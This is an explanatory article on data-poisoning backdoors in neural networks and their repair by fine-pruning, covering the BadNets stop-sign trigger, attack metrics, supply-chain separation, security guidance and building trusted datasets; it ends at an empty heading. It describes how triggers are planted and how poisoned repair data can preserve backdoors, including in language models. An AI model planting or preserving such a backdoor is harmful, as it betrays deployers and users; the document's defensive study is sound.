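# Fine-pruning and retraining: removing backdoors from models trained on poisoned data

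## What a backdoor is and how pruning and fine-tuning are meant to remove it

A backdoor is a behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, word or condition that an attacker chose in advance. On other inputs the model works as its users expect. An attacker can plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means tampering with the examples from which the model learns. The deployer, who later puts the model to use, may not have been involved in training it. Repair is any change to the finished model meant to remove a possible backdoor. Fine-pruning is a kind of repair that deletes the parts of the network that ordinary inputs leave idle (pruning), then briefly trains what remains on data the deployer trusts (fine-tuning). *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) proposed it for image and speech classifiers, and *TARE* (Xu, Xu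 and Zhu, 2026) still includes it among the defences it benchmarks.

### The stop sign with a sticker

The standard illustration comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which attacked a network that finds road signs in pictures from a car-mounted camera and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. To poison the training data, Gu and colleagues copied images of stop signs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each sign, and labelled the copies as speed-limit signs. They repeated the attack with a picture of a bomb in place of the square, and again with a picture of a flower, training a separate network each time.

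| Network | Ordinary signs classified correctly (average) | Ordinary speed-limit signs classified correctly | Stop signs with the sticker classified as speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

They also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This test of a single sign shows that the trigger can work outside edited images, but not how often it does.

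Training adjusts a network to bring its answers closer to the labels across the whole training set, which now includes ordinary stop signs labelled "stop" and stickered ones labelled "speed limit". Only the sticker reliably separates the two groups, so the network can fit both only by learning to read signs and also to detect the sticker and change its answer. Gu and his co-authors picture this as two networks, one that reads signs and one that detects the trigger, with a final layer that overrides the first network's answer when the trigger is present. The attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the customer fixes the design, so training has to fit both jobs into the same set of weights. Gu and colleagues found evidence that it can do so in a network trained to misread all stickered signs, where three groups of neurons in the last image-processing layer became active only when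 the sticker was present.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered or added. Adding m poisoned examples to n clean ones gives a rate of m/(n + m). When the 2018 fine-pruning team rebuilt the road-sign attack, they added one stickered copy of every training image, a rate of 50%. Attacks can also succeed at much lower rates. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked a face-recognition system using a pair of glasses as the trigger. With 57 poisoned images in a training set of about 600,000, a rate of roughly 0.01%, the system misidentified about 90% of the people "wearing" the glasses as the attacker's chosen person. A deployer therefore can't rule out a backdoor just because nearly all of the training data was clean.

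Ordinary testing misses the backdoor because the test images carry no trigger. The yellow-square network scored only 0.7 points below the honestly trained one, and the poisoned face recogniser scored between 97.5% and 98.0%, compared with 97.83% for a clean one. The table shows that accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell in all three poisoned networks, by 12 points in the worst case, but a deployer would need an honestly trained network for comparison to notice the drop, and even then it could have an innocent cause. Guessing at triggers is not promising either, because the attack never worked when Chen and colleagues tried glasses other than the chosen pair. OWASP, the software-security organisation, points out in its guide *Development-time threats* that a model's parameters make no sense to the human eye, so nobody can find the backdoor by reading the model like program code. The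 guide contrasts backdoors with sabotage, which is poisoning that spoils a model's answers to regular inputs and is therefore relatively easy to detect.

A backdoor trigger also differs from the stickers in another well-known road-sign attack. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes black and white stickers that make a sign classifier fail even though nobody tampered with its training. To make such stickers, the attacker must search for a pattern that fools the model. A backdoor attacker instead chooses the pattern first and trains the model to respond to it, and a repair might remove that learned response.

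### What a repair changes inside the network

A neuron is a small calculation. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. In the networks that matter here that function is usually the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

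A neuron's activation is its output. A neuron is active on an input if its activation is above zero and dormant if its activation is zero. In practice, neurons are also called dormant if their activations are nearly zero on ordinary inputs.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, one measuring red edges and one measuring yellow patches, with weights of 0.2 and 3 and a bias of −1. An ordinary stop sign gives 2 for red edges and 0 for yellow, so the sum is 0.4 + 0 − 1 = −0.6 and the activation is 0. Adding a yellow square to the sign raises the yellow input to 1, and the sum becomes 0.4 + 3 − 1 = 2.4. The neuron is therefore dormant on ordinary stop signs and active on those with the yellow square.

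Image classifiers mostly use convolutional layers, which apply one small block of weights (a filter) at every position in the image. The resulting grid of activations is a channel, and all the neurons in it share the same weights. The last convolutional layer of the road-sign network has 256 channels. When researchers talk about pruning "a neuron" from such a layer, they normally mean removing a whole channel.

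Training finds the weights by reducing the loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers lie from the labels. It does so in many gradient steps, each of which moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − α · ∂E/∂w

Here E is the loss, ∂E/∂w is its rate of change with respect to the weight w, and α is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Fine-tuning uses the same rule but starts from the model's existing weights, usually with a small α.

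Plain gradient descent does not change a backdoor neuron that is dormant on every trusted image. Suppose the deployer fine-tunes the invented neuron on ordinary stop signs. Its sum is −0.6, so nudging either weight a little leaves the activation at 0 and the network's output unchanged, which means ∂E/∂w is zero. The weights that carry the neuron's output to the next layer get no update either, because that output is 0.

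### Measuring the backdoor and the ordinary task

Researchers usually judge a repair by two numbers. Clean accuracy covers the model's proper job:

clean accuracy = untriggered inputs classified correctly ÷ all untriggered inputs

The attack success rate covers the backdoor, and its formula depends on the attacker's aim. In a targeted attack, where the attacker wants one particular wrong answer for each triggered input:

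attack success rate = triggered inputs given the attacker's answer ÷ all triggered inputs

In an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do, and the 2018 paper by Liu and colleagues compares accuracy with and without the trigger:

attack success rate = 1 − (accuracy on triggered inputs ÷ clean accuracy)

Suppose a test set has 100 ordinary signs and the model classifies 90 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. Forty of the signs are stop signs, and a tester who knows the trigger puts a yellow square on each. The model classifies 36 of them as speed-limit signs, one as a warning sign and three as stop signs. The targeted attack success rate is 36/40, or 90%. The sign classified as a warning sign doesn't count because the attacker wanted the model to see speed-limit signs. A second model also classifies 90 of the 100 ordinary signs correctly, but its attacker wanted errors of any kind. With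 the trigger on all 100 signs, it classifies nine correctly, so its attack success rate is 1 − 0.09/0.90 = 90%. The rate is lower than the 91% of signs it misclassifies because dividing by clean accuracy adjusts for the errors it would have made without the trigger.

The untargeted formula gives a nonzero attack success rate even for a model with no backdoor. In *BadNets*, the accuracy of the network trained on clean data dropped from 90.0% to 82.0% when the signs carried a yellow square, perhaps because the square covers part of the sign. That gives an attack success rate of about 9%. The network that Gu and colleagues had poisoned to misread every stickered sign dropped from 86.4% to 1.3%, a rate of 98.5%. The best result one could reasonably expect from repairing this network would be a rate of about 9%.

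Clean accuracy is an average across classes, so it can hide a large loss in one of them. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) applied fine-pruning to a classifier for 43 kinds of traffic sign with a *BadNets* backdoor. Attack success fell to 0.00% and clean accuracy rose by 0.94 points, but accuracy on the worst-affected class fell by 10.74 points. A deployer should expect the two overall figures to be worse, because Song and colleagues chose how much to prune using the real trigger, which a deployer would not usually have.

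### What the deployer knows

A deployer cannot compute the attack success rate without the trigger. The deployer has the model's weights, so it can run the model, inspect its activations and modify it in any way. It also has a trusted dataset, meaning examples it believes are free of poison, and can measure clean accuracy on part of that data. It does not have the poisoned examples. It also does not know whether the model has a backdoor, so it must be willing to repair a model that may have nothing wrong with it.

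Many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and have little or no view of the training data, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The report is the final one from a multi-year programme on backdoors (which it calls trojans) run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, and the programme concentrated on finished models for this reason. The 2018 fine-pruning work assumed an even worse case, in which the attacker runs the entire training process and may set weights by hand. An attacker who can only add examples to the training data has fewer ways to hide a backdoor from a repair.

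Filtering suspicious examples out of the training data can't help the deployer of an already trained model because, as OWASP notes, it can't be applied retroactively. The deployer can still screen inputs while the model is in use, but screening leaves the backdoor in place and has to catch the trigger every time. In *Neural Trojans*, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) tested screening on a network that reads handwritten digits. Their best detector caught 99.8% of triggered inputs but also rejected 12.2% of legitimate ones, a rate at which a road-sign reader would discard about one ordinary sign in eight.

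### From retraining to fine-pruning

*Neural Trojans* also introduced the idea of repairing a model by retraining alone. (Its first author, Yuntao Liu, is not the Kang Liu of the 2018 paper.) The trigger was a "4" printed in a computer font, and in ten poisoned networks it produced the attacker's answer 99.2% of the time on average. Further training on 12,000 clean handwritten digits, a fifth as many as the original training had used, reduced the rate to 5.9%. Clean accuracy fell by about two points, but it fell by about as much in a network that had never had a backdoor, so the loss came from the retraining itself. The result is encouraging, but classifying handwritten digits is an easy task and 12,000 labelled examples are a lot for a deployer to supply.

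Other evidence from the same year looked worse for retraining. Gu and colleagues took a poisoned network that read American signs and retrained it on clean Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6% of those with the sticker, so part of the backdoor had survived. However, they had retrained only the final layers, and the trigger-detecting neurons were in the convolutional layers, which they left unchanged. The experiment shows that this common way of adapting a model to a new task does not repair it, but not that retraining the whole network would fail. The 2018 paper by Liu and colleagues misreads Chen and colleagues when it cites them as having tried limited retraining on held-out data without success. Chen and colleagues started from a face network with clean early layers and trained its last layer on poisoned data, which tests how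 well an attack takes hold, not whether clean data can undo it.

Fine-pruning combines retraining with pruning, which makes use of the discovery that some neurons respond only to the trigger. (Tung, Muralidharan and Mori had used the name in 2017 for a way of compressing networks while adapting them to new tasks.) The deployer runs the trusted inputs through the model and records the average activation of each channel in a late convolutional layer. The deployer then removes channels one at a time, starting with the most dormant, until accuracy on the trusted data has dropped by more than the deployer will accept, and fine-tunes the smaller network on the same data. Pruning is meant to remove the neurons that gradient steps cannot change. Fine-tuning recovers lost accuracy and can also disrupt a backdoor that shares its neurons with the ordinary task, which pruning would leave intact. In the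 2018 tests, the combination completely eliminated a face-recognition backdoor, but the backdoor in the road-sign reader still worked 29% of the time. Eight years later, Reese and colleagues concluded that complete removal is still an unsolved problem.

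## Deciding on repair when training and deployment are separated

A repair that may leave part of a backdoor in place is still worth considering if the deployer has no better defence, which is often the case when someone else trained the model. According to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the team that trains a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt) is generally not the team that puts it into production. The two teams may also work in segregated environments, where machines and storage have separate access rights. Segregation stops someone who can tamper with the training data from also tampering with the system in use, but it also keeps the deployer from accessing the training data, which rules out several defences.

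### Three arrangements and the defences they leave open

In outsourced training, the deployer sends a training set and a network design to another company, which sends back the weights. Liu and colleagues assumed this arrangement in 2018. In their setup, the deployer measures the model's accuracy on a validation set, labelled examples that the trainer never sees, and accepts the model only if its accuracy is high enough, for example above a threshold in the service contract. The deployer doesn't know whether the trainer used only the training set it was sent. Filtering that set before sending it removes any poison already in it, but not the examples that a malicious trainer adds later.

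A deployer who downloads a model from a supplier or public repository usually gets the weights without the training data. Even if the original developer is honest, the model may be poisoned, because anyone who handles it along the way can change it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) describes attackers who fine-tune an existing model on poisoned data. Some suppliers keep the weights and sell access to a hosted model instead. Their customers can't repair the model, and OWASP warns that the supplier may change it without telling them.

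In the third arrangement, the separation is within a single organisation. Data engineers collect and process examples in one zone, a second team trains the model in another, and a third team runs it in production. The organisation has everything it needs to filter the data, but the production team may not be allowed to see it. Poisoned examples can enter through the data zone even if the training team does its work honestly.

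The table shows the deployer's usual position in each case. In the single-organisation case, the deployer is the production team, and some defences need the training team's help.

| | Outsourced training | Downloaded model | Separate zones in one organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the deployer holds** | | | |
| Weights | Yes | Yes, unless the supplier only hosts the model | Yes |
| Training data | The set it sent, without the trainer's additions | Usually none | In another zone, perhaps on request |
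| Computing power | Enough for fine-tuning, but not for full training | Varies | Enough, mostly in the training zone |
| Trusted data | The validation set it held back | Whatever it collects itself | Examples that the data zone cannot alter |
| **Which defences it can use** | | | |
| Filtering the training data | Only before sending it | No | Yes, through the training team |
| Training in a way that resists poison | No | No | Yes, through the training team |
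| Repair | Yes | Yes, if it has the weights | Yes |
| Retraining from scratch | Only at the cost it wanted to avoid | Rarely | Yes, if someone can clean the data |
| Screening inputs during use | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Repair is available in all three columns because it needs only the weights, modest computing power and some trusted data. Filtering needs the training set, and so do training methods that limit the influence of poisoned examples. An open textbook from eCampusOntario points out that such training methods help only a defender who controls the training. OWASP also suggests an ensemble, in which several models answer and the deployer ignores any that deviates from the rest. But its version trains those models on random parts of the training set, so a deployer with one finished model can't build it.

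### What separation gives the deployer

Separating training from deployment lets the deployer repair the model where the poisoner can't interfere. Suppose a data engineer slips stickered stop signs into the training set. The training team, unaware of this, trains a road-sign reader on that set and hands over the weights. The production team then prunes the network and fine-tunes it on photographs it took and labelled itself, using machines the engineer can't access. The engineer therefore can't poison those photographs, change the pruning code or put the old weights back.

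Without the boundary, all three would be possible. OWASP makes the same point about another defence, which adds noise to untrusted training data to disrupt any triggers in it. The noise is useless if an attacker can edit the data afterwards. A repair likewise achieves little if the attacker can edit the trusted dataset or the repaired model.

Separating training from deployment also means that the attacker must act first. In the 2018 scenario, the attacker can change the weights in any way before delivery but can't touch them afterwards, so the backdoor has to survive whatever pruning and fine-tuning the deployer chooses. This gives the deployer only a partial advantage, since an attacker who expects fine-pruning can prepare for it.

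### What still crosses the boundary

Separating training from deployment does not stop a backdoor, because the backdoor is part of the weights that must be transferred between them. The transfer is approved, so access controls have no intrusion to block.

A digital signature on the model does not help either. To sign a model, its producer computes a hash of each file (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does), lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. The recipient checks the signature, recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the files and compares them with the manifest. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) explains that a match shows that nobody tampered with the files between signing and verification. It doesn't guarantee that the model is robust, because that depends on its training and data. If someone poisons the data before the producer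 trains and signs the model, the signature is valid even though the model has a backdoor.

Signing a model narrows down where a backdoor could have come from. If a repository alters a signed model, the signature becomes invalid, so a backdoor in a model with a valid signature points to the producer or its own sources. CoSAI advises producers to sign as early as possible, because an insider could alter the model between the end of training and publication.

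Google (2023) lists a compromised training process among the attacks that model signing does not cover. It proposes adapting SLSA, a specification for signed records of how software was built, to cover how a model was trained. A deployer could then refuse a model trained on a dataset known to be poisoned. The record would not help with undiscovered poison, since the deployer would see the correct dataset listed and no sign of a problem. OWASP adds that false or incomplete claims about a model's origin limit the value of any such record.

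An attacker may also change the structure of the network as well as its weights. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks calls such malicious changes architectural backdoors and notes that outsourced training gives an attacker the access needed to make them. Liu and colleagues excluded this possibility by assuming that the attacker must return the agreed design. A deployer who outsources training can enforce this by loading the returned weights into its own copy of the design. For a downloaded model, OWASP suggests listing the layers without loading the model and looking for unknown or custom components.

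A repair changes only the deployer's copy of the model. If the poisoned examples are still in the upstream training set, the next version can learn the same backdoor, and installing it overwrites the repaired weights. Each update could also introduce new poisoned data, even if training starts from the repaired weights, and updates can be frequent. A draft outline from NIST (2026) on securing predictive AI gives two examples, a model that forecasts equipment failures and one that screens job applicants. In both, the organisation keeps updating the model with new outcomes, such as actual repairs or successful hires.

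### What the official guidance recommends

OWASP's guide contains the most direct advice. Its control "segregate data" consists of storing sensitive development data in separate areas with restricted access. This data includes training and test data, model parameters and technical documentation. The guide gives five examples of areas:

- an external area for data obtained from outside
- an application development environment
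- a data engineering environment
- a training environment
- an operational environment for training data collected while the system is in use

According to OWASP, an organisation can apply controls in the training environment against risks from the less protected development areas, such as data poisoning. Under a separate control, which adds noise to training data, OWASP recommends training the model in a trusted environment apart from the rest of the engineering environment. In that trusted environment, the organisation can defend against poison introduced elsewhere.

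These measures protect future training runs. For models that are already trained, OWASP has the control "poison robust model", which it says can be used even on "models that have been obtained from an external source". The control's strategies include pruning, fine-tuning on clean data, and fine-pruning, which combines the two. It also describes Selective Amnesia, a form of fine-tuning that first makes the model forget both its ordinary task and the backdoor. OWASP does not specify where to run the control, but its argument for a trusted training environment applies equally to repair.

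OWASP also separates the deployer's duties from the supplier's. Protecting the model's parameters from tampering and guarding its training set fall to the supplier, because a deployer who receives an already poisoned model can no longer do either. The deployer can apply the "poison robust model" control, manage its suppliers carefully and limit the damage that unwanted behaviour could do. It can also use adversarially robust distillation, which trains a new model to imitate the old one while resisting manipulated inputs.

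The general international security standard for segregation is control 8.31 of ISO/IEC 27002 (2022), which states: "Development, testing and production environments should be separated and secured." Its purpose is to protect production systems and data from development and test activities. The guidance recommends testing changes in a staging environment before applying them to production, and setting rules for who may authorise the move. No single person should be able to change both development and production without prior review and approval. Compilers and other development tools should not be accessible from production systems unless they are needed there.

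Repairing the model in a separate zone between training and production fits the standard's advice about tools better than repairing it on the production system. Fine-pruning involves a short training run, so it needs training software and labelled examples that should not be on a production system. The standard also advises against copying sensitive information into development and test systems unless they have equivalent protection, which matters if the trusted dataset comes from real customers.

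OWASP considers that control 8.31 only partly covers AI. Conventional systems usually keep their sensitive data in production, but AI developers need real data for training, so OWASP recommends further divisions within the development environment. Control 8.30 of the same ISO/IEC standard addresses outsourced development. It suggests that customers obtain evidence of sufficient testing for malicious content on delivery, and a contractual right to audit the supplier. High accuracy on clean data should not count as evidence of such testing.

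NIST's 2025 taxonomy lists pruning, retraining and fine-tuning as steps to take after detecting a backdoor. A deployer who waits for detection depends on the detector, and NIST cautions that methods for inspecting models generally assume fixed trigger patterns. One of these methods also requires the defender to train thousands of extra models for comparison. Fine-pruning has a practical advantage because a deployer can apply it without first detecting a backdoor.

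The 2026 NIST outline comes closer to addressing separate environments. It assumes that the methods of threat modelling and vulnerability analysis are the same whether training takes place inside the system's own security boundary, in another group within the organisation or at a vendor. It proposes scanning for vulnerabilities at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. It also lists separate test environments, provenance and component authenticity as further controls that may be included. None of this is final guidance. The project's web page, renamed *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* in October 2026, still offers the January outline for download.

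*Securing the AI Lifecycle*, from the US research organisation RAND, recommends segmenting and isolating training environments, restricting access to them, watching the training loss for signs of poisoning, and checking test datasets for tampering. These measures are for whoever trains and evaluates the model. Its controls for the development phase do not include pruning or any other backdoor repair, so a deployer who followed only those controls would have no procedure for a model that arrived already poisoned.

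### Repairing, retraining or rejecting the model

Liu and colleagues argue that fine-pruning is attractive only if it takes much less computation than training from scratch. Their fine-tuning of AlexNet, an image network they used for speech, finished within an hour, while they say full training takes more than six days, at least 144 times as long. They report that the networks they tested converged in a few minutes on high-end graphics processors. A processor ten times slower would still need well under a day.

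The comparison probably overstates the time saved in Liu and colleagues' own experiment. They took the six-day figure from other work, and their speech network was trained on only 3,300 recordings, so retraining it would presumably have taken far less time. The figure is a better guide to the case that matters to most deployers, where someone else trained the model on a large dataset. Even then, it leaves out the work of collecting trusted data and testing the result.

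Retraining from random weights discards everything in the old model, but training on the same poisoned examples can plant the backdoor again. A deployer who retrains must therefore either use entirely trusted data or filter the old training set successfully. NIST reports that filtering works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data and less well against stealthy attacks. A filter might have to find very few poisoned examples, as the face-recognition attack with the glasses shows. Repairing the model thoroughly with a small trusted dataset could be safer than retraining it from scratch on a large one that still contains poison.

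Liu and colleagues describe a possible middle course in which the deployer adds random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would remove the backdoor, but they did not establish how much is enough. A very large amount would make the procedure equivalent to training from scratch, requiring as much data and computing power.

Rejecting the model avoids its backdoor, but the deployer then needs a replacement, perhaps from a supplier it knows equally little about. Rejection is the only safe choice if the deployer can't obtain the weights or any trusted data and the possible harm is serious. It is also sensible if the model's signature fails verification or the network contains components that the supplier can't explain.

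In the remaining cases, the decision depends on how strong the suspicion is and how much harm a surviving backdoor could do. If the deployer has no particular reason to suspect the model, repair is a low-effort precaution, provided its effect on ordinary accuracy is acceptable. Good evidence of a backdoor makes the case for rejecting the model much stronger, because whoever planted it may have planted others.

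The road-sign network from 2018 shows why a large improvement may not be enough. Before fine-pruning, it classified fewer than 1% of stickered signs correctly. Afterwards, its clean accuracy was 87.3% and the attack success rate was 28.8%, so it classified 0.873 × (1 − 0.288), or about 62%, of stickered signs correctly. It still misread about 38% of stickered signs, compared with about 13% of ordinary ones. Part of the difference may come from the sticker covering the sign. Even so, a car maker should not accept that result merely because the repair was quick, though a company sorting holiday photographs reasonably might.

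### The order of work inside the boundary

The guidance and the repair procedure fit together in six steps. They assume a repair zone that the upstream team cannot enter.

1. Receive the model. The deployer verifies the supplier's signature, if there is one, and records the hashes of the original files. It also checks the file format before loading anything, since some formats can run hidden code when a program opens them. CoSAI gives a ban on one such format, pickle, as an example of a deployment rule. An unmodified copy stays in storage so that the deployer can repeat the repair or investigate later.

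2. Repair it. The deployer prunes and fine-tunes the model using its own software and trusted dataset. The upstream team should not supply either, because a contaminated trusted dataset can preserve the backdoor.

3. Test the result. ISO/IEC recommend a test environment that matches production as closely as possible, and independent acceptance testing to show that a system works as expected "and only as expected". The second half is hard to show for a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows. The testers need examples that played no part in the repair, and the organisation should fix its pass mark beforehand.

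4. Freeze the version that passed. OWASP recommends recording checksums or fingerprints of the approved weights and comparing them before deployment. Any further change produces a model that nobody has tested. This includes quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory, so the deployer should do it before the tests.

5. Sign the frozen model. The supplier's signature no longer matches, because the repair changed the weights, and CoSAI calls for a new signature on any fine-tuned or otherwise altered model. The deployer can attach signed statements about the original file, the repair and the test results. Production systems should verify the signature just before loading the model and accept only the repair team's key. This prevents anyone from installing the supplier's unrepaired version directly.

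6. Repeat the work at each update. ISO/IEC's advice on managing changes includes fall-back arrangements, so the previous repaired version can remain in service while the team repairs and tests the new one. The team must measure the activations again instead of reusing its old list of channels to prune, because a new training run can put the backdoor in different neurons.

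## Assembling the trusted dataset

During a repair, the team uses the trusted dataset to rank the neurons, fine-tune the pruned network and test the result. Ranking doesn't require labels, but the team needs them to measure accuracy when deciding how much to prune, and to fine-tune and test the network.

### Splitting the data three ways

Each use needs its own examples, because a model tends to score too well on examples that shaped it. A network can memorise a small fine-tuning set, so high accuracy on that set is little evidence of how it will handle new inputs. The problem is milder for the ranking examples, which the team uses to choose how much to prune and perhaps when to stop fine-tuning. Each choice favours the version that happens to do well on those particular examples, so a fair score has to come from examples that influenced no decision. Liu and colleagues pruned and fine-tuned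 with the same data. This is the least harmful way to reuse examples when they are scarce, but it leaves the team no way to notice memorisation during fine-tuning.

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes. A deployer with 5% of that amount has 2,500 images, or 250 per class, and might divide them like this:

| Part | Images | Per class | Use |
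|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 500 | 50 | Recording activations, deciding when to stop |
| Fine-tuning | 1,500 | 150 | Training the pruned network |
| Testing | 500 | 50 | One final measurement |

The margin of error for an accuracy p measured on n images is about

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that is 90% accurate, this gives ±2.6 points on the 500 test images and ±8.3 points on the 50 from a single class. The test images are therefore enough to detect a collapse in accuracy, but a two-point loss could easily go unnoticed. Moving 500 images from fine-tuning to testing would narrow the overall margin to ±1.9 points but leave less data for the repair.

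### How much data a repair needs

Xu and colleagues measured how much extra trusted data helps remove backdoors. They trained ten pairs of ResNet-18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, one of each pair with a *BadNets* backdoor and one without. They removed the least active 30% of channels from each of the larger convolutional layers, then fine-tuned for ten passes over the trusted data. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models without pruning. They counted a backdoor as removed if its attack success rate was at most 5%.

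| Trusted data, as a share of the training set | Accuracy lost to fine-pruning, never-poisoned models | Accuracy lost to fine-pruning, poisoned models | Backdoor removed by fine-pruning | Backdoor removed by fine-tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (500 images) | 3.79 points | 3.80 points | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 2% | 3.19 | 3.10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 2.5% | 2.88 | 2.72 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
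| 5% (2,500 images) | 2.17 | 2.27 | 9 of 9 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 1.72 | 1.62 | 9 of 9 | 1 of 10 |
| 20% | 1.21 | 1.04 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 100% | 0.28 | −0.05 | 9 of 9 | 10 of 10 |

With fine-pruning, more data mainly reduced the loss of accuracy, since 500 images were enough to remove nearly every backdoor. At the learning rate used here, whether fine-tuning alone removed the backdoor depended on the amount of data. The deployer in the worked split fine-tunes on 1,500 images, or 3% of the training set, so it should expect to lose between 2.2 and 2.9 points of accuracy, rather than the 2.17 in the 5% row.

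Ten passes over a larger dataset also involve more gradient steps, and Xu and colleagues attribute the trend to the extra training rather than the extra data. But increasing the number of passes over 5% of the data from ten to 100 reduced the average loss across six repair settings only from 2.51 to 2.20 points. This suggests that a deployer can't make up for missing images by reusing the ones it has.

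Heavier pruning needs more data. When the same team pruned 20% of a clean ResNet-18, the loss was 2.83 points with 1% of the data and 0.30 with all of it. When it pruned 60%, the loss was 27.83 points with 1% of the data and 1.10 with all of it. A deployer with a few hundred images should prune cautiously.

Other methods reportedly work with similar amounts of trusted data or less. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (*META-SIFT*, 2022) used 1,000 clean images to repair a German traffic sign classifier whose backdoor worked 97.43% of the time. Neural Cleanse lowered that rate to 18.83%, and I-BAU lowered it to 12.58%. Both methods estimate the trigger, add it to some of the trusted images and fine-tune the model to ignore it. Xu and colleagues removed a backdoor from a language model with seven billion parameters by training it further on 250 examples, although they tried this on only one poisoned model.

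*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest trusted dataset. Its method compares the suspect model's weights with those of a briefly trained clean reference and removes the directions of change that only the suspect model has. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images, training the reference for two steps of eight examples each was enough to find nearly the same directions as a fully trained clean model would give. But the defender also needs the original weights from before the suspect fine-tuning, which are public in the paper's setting.

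These figures don't apply to every kind of repair. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied users who download an encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into features, and have the resources to train only a small classifier on top of it. The researchers applied I-BAU and another fine-tuning method, FT-SAM, to that classifier alone. Even with clean data equal to half the training set, accuracy under one attack fell from 81.30% before the repair to below 28% after it.

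The choice of examples matters too. Xu and colleagues repaired one poisoned language model three times, using a different random draw of 2,000 instructions each time. All three repairs removed the backdoor, but one lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by 8.60 points, while the other two raised it slightly. A deployer with enough data can repeat the repair on a second draw before deciding that a method reduces performance too much.

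### Poisoned examples in the trusted dataset

A few poisoned examples can ruin the repair even when the trusted dataset is large enough. Zeng and colleagues replaced some of the 1,000 clean traffic sign images with poisoned ones and repeated the repairs. With eight poisoned images, the attack success rate after I-BAU rose from 12.58% to 81.82%. With 30, the rate after Neural Cleanse rose from 18.83% to 62.67%. They think I-BAU is more sensitive because it adds its estimated trigger to fewer images, so the poisoned images can more easily outweigh them.

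They did not test fine-pruning, but its two stages probably differ in how much contamination they tolerate. The invented neuron in the stop-sign example has an activation of 2.4 on signs with a yellow square and 0 on the rest. Eight stickered signs among 1,000 would raise its average activation to only 0.019, so pruning would probably still remove it early. Fine-tuning is more vulnerable, because each pass would again teach the network the attacker's label for those eight signs. Poison in the test part makes the evaluation less accurate. If a stickered stop sign is labeled "speed limit", a repaired model that reads it correctly is marked wrong.

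A random part of the training data has roughly the same poisoning rate as the rest, so holding it back does not avoid the problem. At a rate of 1%, a random sample of 2,500 images would contain about 25 poisoned ones. At 0.01%, the rate in the face-recognition attack with the glasses, a sample of that size would have a 78% chance of containing none. The deployer doesn't know the rate, so it can't tell which case applies.

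### Picking a clean subset out of suspect data

Meta-Sift, the method that Zeng and colleagues proposed, looks for clean examples inside a contaminated dataset. It relies on the fact that a model trained only on clean data does badly on poisoned data, where the labels or the images follow a different pattern. The method therefore looks for the subset B whose model has the greatest loss on everything left out:

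choose B to maximise Σ L(θ(B), z), summed over the examples z outside B

Here θ(B) is the model weights obtained by training on B, and L is the loss on one example. B must contain at least half the data, on the assumption that poisoned examples are a minority. Trying every subset is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts these example weights by gradient steps. It does this several times, scores randomly cropped, rotated and blurred copies of each image, averages the results and keeps the top-scoring images in every class.

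The 1,000 images selected from CIFAR-10 included no poisoned images under any of twelve attacks. I-BAU reduced attack success to 10.65% when it used images selected this way from the traffic-sign data, slightly better than with randomly chosen clean images. The method also withstood two attacks designed to defeat it by adding noise to the poisoned images. It is reliable only when selecting up to about 5% of the dataset, which is enough to repair a model but too little to train a good one from scratch.

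Zhang and colleagues found that Meta-Sift selected poisoned images when they trained only a classifier on top of a downloaded encoder. Their replacement method selects 1% of each class, choosing images that belong to their class's largest cluster at several layers of the network and have the same neighbours at each of those layers. The selection contained no poisoned images in 212 of 225 combinations of dataset, attack and poisoning rate.

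They then enlarge this selection by training the model on the remaining data while teaching it wrong labels for the selected images. This makes the model worse at clean images generally, so the images with the highest loss are probably clean. When they stopped at 10% of the dataset, at most about 0.2% of the selection was poisoned. When they continued to half of the dataset, one selection of 2,500 images contained 82 poisoned ones, or 3.3%, although they report a rate below 1% in the text. A deployer should stop well before half, because 30 poisoned images in 1,000, or 3%, spoiled Neural Cleanse.

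A deployer who already has a few clean examples can search for the poisoned ones instead. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes a detector that needs at least one clean example per class. Someone who downloaded only the weights could still use sifting on images they collected from the web.

### When clean data helps to create a backdoor

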